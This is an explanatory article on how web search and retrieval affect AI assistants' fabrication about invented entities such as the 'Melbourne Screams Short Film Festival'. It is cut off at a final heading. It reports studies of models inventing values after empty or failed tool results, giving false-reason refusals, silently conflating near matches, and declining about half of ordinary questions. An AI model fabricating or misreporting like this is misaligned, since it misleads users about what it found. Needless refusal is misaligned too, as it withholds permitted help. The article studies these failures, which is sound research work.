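# What web search does to fabrication about things that do not exist

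## Invented names, and why search is expected to help

When a user asks about a festival, disease, product or person that does not exist, an AI assistant built on a large language model sometimes supplies a date, a place and a short history anyway. Fabrication means stating details about a named thing that are neither true nor supported by the evidence. A nonexistent entity is a person, organisation, work, place, event or term that a user names but that does not exist. Many questions about such entities are presupposing questions, which take the entity's existence for granted, as "When did the festival start?" does. The assistant must then either contradict the user or accept the false premise. Most large assistants can now use a search engine, and many people hope this will solve the problem, because a search that finds nothing should lead to the answer "I found nothing".

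*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test set of more than 60,000 invented names, includes the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival among its printed examples. Nobody seems to have taken up the name since, as exact-name searches of the web, news and Wikipedia in late 2026 found no such festival. The name does have at least two near matches, which are real entities whose names resemble the one the user gave. FilmFreeway, a site where festivals invite submissions, lists a Melbourne Short Film Festival that dates from 2018, and ScreenHub's *Melbourne Short Film Festival* notice gives the same year. ACCA, an art centre in the city, announced a horror programme called "Screams on Screen" for early 2024.

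### Memory, a fixed collection, the live web

An assistant without search answers closed-book, using only what training stored in the model's parameters. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the task to an exam for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand. The researchers trained Google's T5 models to answer general-knowledge questions given only the question. The largest models did about as well as many systems that looked things up. But training did not guarantee that a model would learn any particular fact, and when a model was uncertain it still produced realistic-looking answers. Systems that look things up usually indicate which text they used, but a closed-book answer gives no such indication, so a reader cannot tell a remembered founding year from a guessed one.

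Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turns each passage z into a vector d(z), and another turns the question x into a vector q(x). The retriever weights passages by how well the two vectors agree:

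p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

It keeps the K best passages (five or ten during training). The generator then reads the question together with each passage, and in the simpler of the two versions the probability of an answer y is a weighted sum over those passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The formula ranks passages only against each other and sets no minimum score, so a question about Melbourne Screams would still retrieve K passages, all of them about something else.

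Grounding means basing an answer on retrieved text, and retrieval alone does not ensure it. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on questions from real web queries and found that it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy spans from the passages would have scored zero. Being able to answer from memory helps when the subject is real and the passages are incomplete, but it also allows a system to fabricate answers about a nonexistent entity, for which it has nothing correct to remember.

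A search tool is a function that the model can call to query a search engine while it is answering. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, a Claude model's output triggers the search, the company's servers run it and return the results, and the cycle can repeat before the final answer. A single-fact question typically takes one to three searches. Google describes a similar sequence for its Gemini models, in which the model first assesses whether a search could improve the answer, then writes one or more queries, and then composes a reply from the results, with links from parts of the reply to web sources. In both designs, the model can answer without searching.

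Failing to find a name on the live web is stronger evidence that the thing does not exist than failing to find it in a fixed collection, because the web covers far more. The December 2018 copy of Wikipedia cannot contain anything that began in 2019, and it leaves out most small festivals of any year, so a festival's absence there is weak evidence. But anyone can add to the web at any time. The name Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival now appears in a public paper, and a search engine that indexes the paper could return a page containing that exact name, though the page lists it as invented.

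### The closed-book baseline

Jung and Gonen wanted plausible names that refer to nothing real. For entities (events, creative works and places), they started from real names, mostly of events in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Their program counted two- and three-word sequences within each category. It used frequent sequences, such as "Battle for", as frames and rarer words and phrases, such as "Wagner", as fillers, producing names like "Battle for Wagner". "Short Film Festival" appears to be another frame and "Melbourne Screams" another filler. For technical terms, the program also blended words. It combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then swapped the blend into a real term to make "entermolecule chemistry". This produced 62,411 names, made up of 36,901 terms and, according to the paper's table, 25,510 entities. The researchers removed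 names likely to refer to humans for privacy reasons, so the set contains few or no people and provides little evidence about invented people, whom users also ask about.

To check that nothing real had these names, the researchers searched for each one in Dolma, a text corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, code, academic papers and encyclopedias. They kept a name only if it had no exact match in any of four capitalization patterns. The lack of a match is strong evidence but not proof, because the corpus ends in 2023 and may leave out small events.

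Two human raters found the invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific (2.64 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). Some read more like loose descriptions than names ("Delta Air train crash"), and a model might take such a phrase to refer to a real event.

Each name then went into questions of several types. One type asks outright whether the thing exists ("Is 'X' a real event?"). The others presuppose that it does and ask what it is, when it took place or where. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained. Abstention here means withholding a direct answer, for whatever stated reason, and the judge's instructions were correspondingly broad: a response counted if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out a problem with the question, asked for context or answered a revised question. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with four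 human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of the N responses that did not abstain:

HR = (1/N) Σ 1[response i does not abstain]

The six smaller models that answered questions about the whole set had an average rate of 16.2% when asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when asked what it is or means. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for four models on a balanced subset of 1,200 entities.

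| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 29.33 | 28.59 | 33.25 | 36.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google, open weights) | 47.50 | 85.99 | 77.33 | 85.17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning (OpenAI, open weights) | 4.68 | 61.51 | 56.18 | 80.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open weights) | 7.41 | 7.92 | 1.33 | 3.67 |

GPT-OSS shows the effect of presupposition most clearly. When asked directly, it almost never said that an invented entity existed, but when asked where the same entities were, it named a place or otherwise treated them as real four times in five. So it could often reject an invented name, but usually didn't when the question assumed the entity existed. Gemma 3 12B also has a wide gap. On the 920 invented festivals in the full set, it failed to abstain on 67.61% of existence questions and 97.17% of date questions, so it would probably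 have supplied a year for Melbourne Screams.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost no such gap on entities because it accepted 29% of them even when asked directly whether they existed. On technical terms it showed the expected gap, with 2.83% on existence and 35.00% on meaning. The vagueness of the invented entity names may explain part of the difference, though Jung and Gonen did not test that.

None of these models is the newest in its line, so the rates above are not estimates for current assistants. Google's documentation, for example, already lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and several other Gemini 3 models as able to use search. Larger models within a family were not reliably better either. Qwen 3, a series of open models from Alibaba, improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion, where its rate on questions about place rose from 16.08% to 43.09%.

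Llama's low rates have a drawback. Jung and Gonen also asked about common, real things and found that the models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on real ones too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of what models know about named entities, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. An assistant that declines half of what people ask will rarely fabricate, but few people will want to use it.

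Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates over 64 combinations of model, question type and name type. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rates for rare real names, but at only 0.322 with the rates for common ones. In other words, models treat a festival that does not exist much as they treat one that few people have written about. They have little stored information about either, so a model answering closed-book has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

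### What search is supposed to change

Search gives the model outside evidence. A small real festival will usually have a page somewhere, and an invented one should have none. The expectation under test is therefore that after a failed search, the assistant will give a report of absence instead of fabricating, meaning it will tell the user that it found no sign of the named thing. Google makes a more general claim for its search tool, saying it will reduce hallucinations by "basing responses on real-world information". Jung and Gonen also remark that web search often helps commercial assistants abstain when asked about the invented names they used.

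There is good early evidence that retrieval makes answers more factual, but it concerns subjects that exist. Lewis and colleagues had people judge 452 pairs of generated trivia questions, one from a system with retrieval and one from a system without. The judges found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other in 7.1%. Every subject was real and came from a quiz, so there was normally something to retrieve, and the test did not measure what happens when there is nothing.

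For web search to help as expected, the assistant has to run a search, and the results have to indicate that nothing matched the festival. The model then has to treat the lack of matches as information about the festival, instead of filling the gap from memory, and tell the user that it found no match. When a search through Anthropic's tool succeeds but matches nothing, the tool returns an empty list, not an error. The list comes without an explanation, so the model has to interpret it.

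Suppose a user asks when the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival started. The assistant could give any of the first four answers below. The fifth shows the corresponding mistake about something that exists.

- Report of absence: the assistant says that it searched and found no festival of that name.
- Flagged alternative: it says that it found no such festival, but that there is a Melbourne Short Film Festival, which dates from 2018, and asks whether the user meant that one.
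- Silent conflation: it answers "2018". Conflation means attributing a near match's facts to the entity the user named without saying so.
- Invention: it gives a year that belongs to nothing, perhaps with a founder and a venue.
- False denial: it tells a user who asked about the real Melbourne Short Film Festival that no such festival exists.

Silent conflation is the hardest of these for a user to catch, because the year is correct for something else and the assistant can link to a real page that gives it. False denial matters because an assistant risks it by learning to report absence too readily, and a test made up only of invented names cannot detect it.

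PhantomBench counts a response as abstaining if it reports that the thing does not exist, offers a flagged alternative, asks for more context, or guesses at what the words of the name might mean together. When the researchers sorted abstentions more finely, they included a category for responses that avoid the question while still treating the thing as real. They also found false claims in some abstentions. A low hallucination rate is therefore an upper limit on the plainest kind of fabrication, but it does not show how often a model said that the thing could not be found.

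The answer a user gets depends heavily on what the search returns, and three kinds of result matter most. The first is an empty result, where a search or lookup runs without error but returns no usable content. The second is a set of near matches, which a loosely worded query about Melbourne, screams and short films would very probably return. The third is a page that treats the invented thing as real, because someone wrote a joke, a hoax, a piece of fiction or a machine-generated article about it. Melbourne Screams has no such page so far, but one person could make one in an afternoon.

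## From the user's question to the results page

Before an assistant reads anything about the invented Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, the model has to call the search tool and write a query, and a search engine has to choose which pages to return. Either the model or the engine can easily drop the word "Screams", which leaves "Melbourne Short Film Festival", the exact name of a real event.

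### Whether the model searches at all

Language models have internal signals that track whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Google's Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many components of which few are active at once, then let them compare the two groups. If f(j) is the share of names on which component j is active, the score for an "unknown" component is:

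s(j) = f(j, unknown names) − f(j, known names)

A score near 1 means the component is active almost only on unfamiliar names. The best components worked for all four kinds of entity. They also affected behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in the smaller chat model, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

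Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Components that lead to a "can't answer" reply appear to be active by default, and components for familiar people and topics suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name triggers this suppression and the model answers basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger it, so the model replies that it has no definite record of him. The mechanism can also fail. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model credited him with a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" components even though the model lacked the answer. These are case studies, and the team reports that its tracing method gives satisfying insight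 for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Every word in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" is common, and a model will have seen "Short Film Festival" many times in training. The Karpathy case suggests that such a name could set off a weak "known" signal, but this is an inference, and some evidence is against it. In Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the "unknown" component is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", each one word away from a famous title. If the "known" signal fires, the model has little information about the festival to draw on. *Contrastive Projection* (2026), which presents a method for translating a model's internal state into words, reports that real names bring up associated facts, such as alternating current for Tesla, but that it found only fragments of the name for invented people.

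Those experiments concern answering from memory. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) looks for a similar signal of whether a model needs a tool. The researchers made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. A simple classifier predicted this label from the model's internal state before the model had written anything. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models. This is the chance that the classifier ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't. So the models' internal states contain usable information about when they need a tool, but the models don't always act on it.

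Assistants differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the difference comes from the standing instructions companies give their models. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini raised its searches only from 140 to 169, so most of the gap between those two comes from the models themselves.

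The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about news from after their training data ended. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of the questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and 82% of those that didn't. For Grok 4 Fast, the rates were 99% and 77%. "When did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival start?" has no time cue. The study is preliminary, and its software gave different models different instructions, so comparing cued and uncued questions within one model is more reliable than comparing models.

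Mistral Small, another model in that study, did not search on 152 of 191 news questions, and on 90 of those 152 it chose "not enough information". If a user asked about an invented festival, that answer would avoid fabrication, but the assistant could not truthfully say it had searched and found nothing.

### From question to query

When a model does search, it rarely passes on the user's words unchanged. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the queries that ChatGPT ran for up to 80 real user questions, repeating most of them 20 times. GPT-5.2 Instant searched for the user's exact question in 5.5% of runs, while GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking did so in none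 of the recorded runs.

For the festival question, a natural rewrite is "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival founding year". This query still presupposes that the festival exists, while "does the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival exist" leaves that open. A search engine may return many of the same pages for both, since few web pages discuss whether a festival is real. But "founding year" favours pages that state one, and the model could use any of those years as its answer.

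The presupposition that a named thing exists is easy to overlook. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) includes instructions for labelling queries that take something for granted. Under these instructions, "Who is the king of France now?" counts because it presupposes that France has a king, but "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" does not, because it assumes only that the book exists. That is sensible for a real book. When a query names an invented festival, though, the false assumption is that the festival exists, and a rewriting step that followed the same convention would let it through.

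Models also write queries that leave out something essential. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models with built-in search. Two annotators sorted the cases in which a model searched but still answered wrongly. On questions about settled facts, they blamed the query for 49.8% to 59.9% of the failures, depending on the model. That category covers queries that underspecify what the user wants, omit key entities or constraints, or change the question into something irrelevant. The paper's counts of wrong answers differ between tables, so these shares are rough. The questions also had real answers, so omitting a word usually meant missing the right page, whereas omitting "Screams" from an invented name means finding a page that looks right.

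A second query can correct the first or move further from the user's question. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million search requests from automated agents and found that, on average, 54% of the terms added to a query had already appeared in text retrieved earlier in the session. Usually this is how a search should develop. But if the first results describe the Melbourne Short Film Festival, the agent may well add its venue or organiser's name to the next query, and the results will then look more consistent but be less relevant to the user's question. Often there is no second round. Even GPT-5.4 Thinking, which usually searches several times, used more than one round in only 10.8% of Jiang and colleagues' runs on factual lookups.

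### How an engine picks passages

The older way to search is to match words. The engine keeps an index of which pages contain which words, and gives more credit for rare words than for common ones. In a simple version, the score of page d for query q is

score(q, d) = Σ tf(t, d) · log(N / n(t))

where the sum runs over the words t in the query, tf(t, d) is how often t occurs on the page, N is the number of pages and n(t) is the number of pages containing t. Suppose, with invented counts, that an index holds a million pages, "festival" occurs on 100,000 of them and "screams" on 1,000. Using logarithms to base 10, one occurrence of "festival" is worth 1 and one occurrence of "screams" is worth 3. A page about the horror programme "Screams on Screen" would do well on this measure, although it concerns a different event.

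PhantomBench includes invented drug names such as "Clutterine", and if no page in the index contains that string, a plain word search for it returns nothing. The words in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", however, all occur on real pages. An engine that accepts pages containing only some of the words will always find many, and one that requires all five can still find a long events listing where they appear far apart.

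Embedding search, the usual method in RAG, compares meanings instead of words. The engine compares the query's vector with each passage's, typically by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Its only difference from the dot product q · d, which Lewis and colleagues used, is that it ignores the vectors' lengths. The network that makes the vectors breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, so even "Clutterine" gets a vector, and every passage in the collection gets a similarity score against it.

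The engine then applies the top-k rule. Like Lewis and colleagues' retriever, it returns the k most similar passages, however poor the best match is. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup in which the embedding model E5-base searched an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia, with the same k for every language model. Half of their questions had no answer, some because they rested on a false premise. One of their examples is about the number of eggs that tigers lay. Under a top-k rule, a search for that number returns as many passages as a search for the number of cubs tigers have.

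### A worked example with a threshold

Suppose k is 5 and the collection contains passages about Australian film festivals. The scores below are invented for illustration. All five festivals are real, but none is the one the user named.

| Passage about | Similarity (invented) | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne Short Film Festival | 0.86 | keep | keep | discard |
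| St Kilda Film Festival, Melbourne | 0.81 | keep | discard | discard |
| Monster Fest, Melbourne | 0.79 | keep | discard | discard |
| Melbourne International Film Festival | 0.74 | discard | discard | discard |
| Flickerfest, Sydney | 0.70 | discard | discard | discard |

With no threshold, the model receives all five passages. A threshold τ keeps a passage only if its similarity is at least τ. At 0.75 the model gets three passages about three different festivals, which hints that the search has not identified one. At 0.85 it gets only the Melbourne Short Film Festival, so the stricter filter has removed that hint and kept the most misleading passage. Of these thresholds, only 0.90 returns no passages, which is the correct result for this name.

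But the same threshold applies to every other question. Suppose another user asks about a small festival that does exist, but the collection mentions it only in one sentence of a town council's list of summer events. The vector represents the whole passage, which is mostly about markets and fireworks, so its similarity to the query might be only 0.77. Keeping that passage requires a τ of at most 0.77, but discarding the near match in the table requires a τ above 0.86, so no value does both. A system set to 0.90 would give the model no results for the real festival, and the model might then wrongly say that the festival does not exist.

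Real scores will differ, and some thresholds will separate some names correctly. But a near match can easily outscore a brief mention of the right thing, because similarity measures how alike two texts are, not whether they refer to the same festival. Thresholds also don't carry over between embedding models. Some models score even unrelated texts above 0.7, so a cutoff that is strict for one model lets nearly everything through with another.

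### Spelling, dropped words and quotation marks

Web engines combine word matching and embeddings with further steps for people who type carelessly, such as spelling correction, which looks for a similar string that the user is more likely to have meant. In textbook form, the engine picks the correction c that maximises P(c) · P(q | c), where P(c) reflects how common c is and P(q | c) how likely someone is to type q when they mean c. This works well for "Michael Joordan", a misspelling that activated Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" component, but badly for names that are unfamiliar because they are invented. "Clutterine" may turn into the nearest common word, and "Screams" is only two letters away from "Screens". A results page made for people often shows a notice of such a change, but a search tool that passes on only titles, addresses and excerpts would leave it out.

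Query relaxation means dropping or loosening words when the full query matches too little. The rarest word is often the one that limits the matches, and here that word is "Screams". Once the engine drops it, the remaining words are the full name of the real festival, so that festival's own page matches very well. Google sometimes marks the omitted word as missing beneath a result, but this again helps only if the model receives the mark.

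Putting the name in quotation marks restricts the search to that exact phrase. Jung and Gonen ran a similar check on their text corpus to establish that the names in their study were unused. Assistants seldom start with a quoted search. In Jiang and colleagues' records of GPT-5.4 Thinking, only 1.0% of first-round queries contained a quoted phrase, though the share rose to 22.7% in later rounds. Exact matching also misses a real festival if the user gets one word wrong or a page uses "Fest" for "Festival". When a quoted search fails, some engines fill the page with results for the same words without the quotation marks.

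In RAG based on embeddings, a truly empty result is uncommon by design and normally requires a threshold or some other filter. For web search, Jiang and colleagues counted the main candidate pages that each ChatGPT run brought back. The average was 18.7 with GPT-5.3 Instant, 23.5 with GPT-5.5 Instant, 39.4 with GPT-5.2 Instant and 73.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages come from ordinary questions, so they do not measure how often a search for an invented name finds nothing.

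Narrower searches are more likely to return no results. GPT-5.4 Thinking used the "site:" operator, which usually limits a search to one website, in 25.1% of queries in the first round and 54.7% in later rounds. A search for Melbourne Screams restricted to a festival directory could easily return no pages, as could a lookup in a database that accepts only exact names.

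## When the search returns nothing usable

If a festival directory has no entry for Melbourne Screams, the honest reply is to say so. Whether a model does this depends partly on how the tool reports the failure and partly on whether the model learned anything in training that could pass for an answer.

### Lookups that always fail

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models say after a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records in 16 kinds of internal system, including banking, flights, stock control and medical results. Each question asks for one exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, which a model can't have learned in training because the record is invented. The test software forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, allows more calls on the next two turns and blocks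 them after that. Every call for a given question returns the same unusable reply, so retrying cannot help.

The eight types of reply appear equally often. Two report an error (a server fault or a timeout). The other six have the status "ok" but contain no usable value. An empty result, for example, has a null where the data should be and may come with a message that the query ran and returned no rows.

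A second model then gives each response one of four labels. Suppose the balance lookup returns the string "#Zx!!".

| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the true reason | The account service returned an unreadable value |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | The assistant has no access to balances (the tool exists to provide them) |
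| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | The balance appears to be "#Zx!!", but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is "#Zx!!" |

The dishonest rate (DR) is the share of the N responses that are fabrications (N_F) or unfaithful refusals (N_U):

DR = (N_F + N_U) / N

In 336 of the items, the question asks for something the tool was never said to provide, so a refusal that mentions this limit is true. Sethi and colleagues excluded those items from the main analysis, leaving 688. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, using a deployment-style prompt with an instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The dishonest rate was 14.10%, from 96 fabrications and one unfaithful refusal. With a neutral prompt that lacked this instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The table shows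 both rates as percentages, with each figure based on 86 responses.

| What the tool returns | Status | Deployment prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted value ("[REDACTED]") | ok | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| Corrupted value ("#Zx!!") | ok | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| Outdated or expired value | ok | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| Reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 | 8.1 |
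| Server error | error | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Timeout | error | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The researchers also tried the prompts that come with three popular toolkits for building agents. Rates ranged from 12.06% with smolagents to 24.67% with CrewAI, but the comparison is rough because the CrewAI test used a simpler procedure and different items.

### Why an error message is safer than an empty success

Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 responses to an error were dishonest. An error status makes it explicit that there is no value to report, whereas with an "ok" status the model has to infer from the content that the lookup failed.

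How hard that is seems to depend on what appears where the answer should be. The model can copy "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!" into a sentence about the balance as if it were a value. An empty or truncated reply leaves a visible gap and nothing to copy. Sethi and colleagues explain the pattern in roughly this way, though they did not test the explanation separately. A reply without the needed field also leaves a gap, yet its rate was 14.0%, perhaps because the model can use values from the remaining fields instead.

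In the 45.3% rate for redacted values, a response that says the balance is "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, just like one that makes up a dollar amount, but a user can see that something is wrong with the first. The rate for empty results is more relevant to an invented festival. It is based on seven dishonest responses out of 86, with a simple 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%.

The team repeated part of the experiment on three other models. Fabrication was again more common with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 17.49 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.24 on GPT-OSS 120B and 15.33 on GPT-OSS 20B. The smaller models had higher rates overall. The breakdown by type of failure comes only from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

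None of the four is a leading model in late 2026, and looking up an account in a company database differs from searching the web. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also from the same family as the main model, and the researchers compared its labels with one person's on only 30 responses. The sharp difference between errors and "ok" replies is more convincing than any single rate and suggests that much of the problem comes from how tools report failure. An instruction to state first whether retrieval had succeeded cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%.

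*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) reports far more fabrication. It tested four models on 12 simulated tools that returned empty, null or malformed content with a success status, and 56.6% of valid responses were fabrications. Unfaithful refusals rose from 0.25% to 3.95% when the prompt included a standard line about protecting privacy and data security. A refusal on privacy grounds would be especially misleading if a user asked about an invented person, because it would imply that the person exists.

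In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial data services and found a further problem with empty successes that simulated tools leave out. They asked one people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The code "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none, and the service reported success both times. It did not recognise the second term, but its reply looked the same as a true count of zero. Across 27 vendors, silent failure depended on how the service published its rules. When software could check the allowed values automatically, all 111 bad requests that the services did not correct produced an error, but when the rules appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 such requests failed silently.

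### Falling back on memory

A model that gets nothing from a search can still answer from what it learned in training. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, measured how often this happens. They took 557 questions that a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages could answer, then removed the articles containing the answers. In one condition, the search tool returned the best remaining passages, none of which contained the answer. In another, it returned an empty list. The models' standing instructions were to write "unknown" if they could not answer.

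The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model abstained. The single-article questions are mostly simple factual queries, while the two-article questions require combining facts.

| Model | Single-article: unrelated passages | Single-article: empty list | Two-article: unrelated passages | Two-article: empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 15.2 | 85.6 | 12.3 | 96.7 |
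| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 15.6 | 25.3 | 40.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Search-R1 (research model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-8B answered 79.0% of single-article questions wrongly when the search returned unrelated passages, but only 11.7% when it returned an empty list. One likely reason is that an empty list contains nothing to copy. Across the models, 65% of the wrong answers given with unrelated passages repeated words from one of them. Ordinary RAG systems seldom return an empty list, so when they find nothing relevant, they usually give the model unrelated passages.

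Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, hardly abstained. When the search tool reported that it had found no reliable results, Opus abstained on 2.7% of single-article questions and 4.7% of two-article ones. It answered correctly from memory on 46.3% and 43.3% of each, respectively, and gave a wrong or hedged answer on 46.3% and 47.0%. The scoring compares strings of text and counts some correct answers as wrong, so Opus probably did somewhat better. Still, a user would have had little way to tell the correct answers from the mistaken ones, because the required format ended with an answer of only a few words.

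These questions all have real answers, so using memory often helps, and a user may not mind where the answer came from. When the festival is invented, a model that falls back on memory is in the same position as in Jung and Gonen's closed-book tests, except that it has also seen a failed search. Haiku's results suggest that the failed search may have more effect when the model can recall little that is useful. Given the same message about finding no reliable results, Haiku abstained on 34.2% of single-article questions, which it answered correctly from memory 17.1% of the time. It abstained on 80.3% of two-article questions, which it answered correctly from memory only 4.0% of the time. This is encouraging for invented names, but Chandradevan and colleagues did not test any.

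*SilentProbe* describes a case in which a service returned no rows and a model answered from memory that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". Nothing in the reply showed that the figure had not come from the service. Models invented a figure in 12% of the 94 runs that ended with no rows.

An agent can also invent a detail that neither its context nor its memory supports. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to get a colleague's approval for deleting some code repositories. When the colleague asked something the agent had no information about, it replied "1-2 weeks". A made-up founding year would be similar, because the question calls for a number and the answer has the right form.

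### Negative rejection in older and newer tests

Chen and colleagues tested a related case in RGB, a set of tests published in 2024, before the current generation of search tools. In its negative rejection test, the model receives only passages that do not contain the answer and should decline to answer. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) repeated the test with two older OpenAI models and five ways of preparing the passages. The best rejection rates were 42.66% for GPT-4o-mini and 33% for GPT-3.5. Organising the text as a network of linked facts lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to 12.66%.

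Those scores are weak evidence about current systems, and even the same model's scores vary greatly from test to test. On *FDARxBench* (2026), which asks questions about US drug documents, GPT-4o-mini correctly abstained 99.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 99.3%, GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4%. But Opus 4.6 also wrongly refused the smallest share of the factual questions it should have answered, 11.1% compared with 20.7% for GPT-5.2.

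Chandradevan and colleagues' condition with unrelated passages works as a newer version of negative rejection, and the two Claude 5.5 models score very low on it. Opus 5.5 abstained on 0.4% of single-article questions and 2.0% of two-article ones, but it answered about 41% of each set correctly from memory. A low rejection score on questions about real things therefore reflects both useful recall and invention. A model cannot correctly recall the founding year of an entity that doesn't exist, so a test of invented names separates the two more cleanly.

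### Reading missing data as zero or "none"

When the retrieved text doesn't mention an event, a model may also claim that the event didn't happen. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked a RAG system how much a company called Green Fields had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The system answered that the company "did not raise any funds" that month, when it should have said the text did not contain the answer.

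That error was rare in their system. An automatic classifier labeled only six of 832 wrong answers as failures to abstain. The figure is rough, because the classifier agreed with human labels on only 40.3% of error types. More importantly, most of the wrong answers were to questions where the documents contained an answer, so the system had fewer chances to fail to abstain.

False claims that no records existed were much more common in the tests by Li and colleagues, where every empty reply came from a misunderstood query. They gave 12 models ordinary tasks and let each model see a service's reply and try again. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with no rows, the model told the user that no matching records existed. In 28% it did so without any caution, and some answers were just "0". Many other answers included a warning. Models tried a different search term in 11 runs, but none found the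 records, because they kept guessing synonyms and the service accepted only a term it had not published. These tests cover very few services, and the researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to access those services.

For an invented festival, the answer "none" can be wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a user asks how many films Melbourne Screams showed in 2023, and a database lookup returns no rows. "None" fits the data, but it suggests that the festival exists and had no programme that year. The user still believes the festival is real and may ask about 2024 next.

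### Reporting searches and findings that never happened

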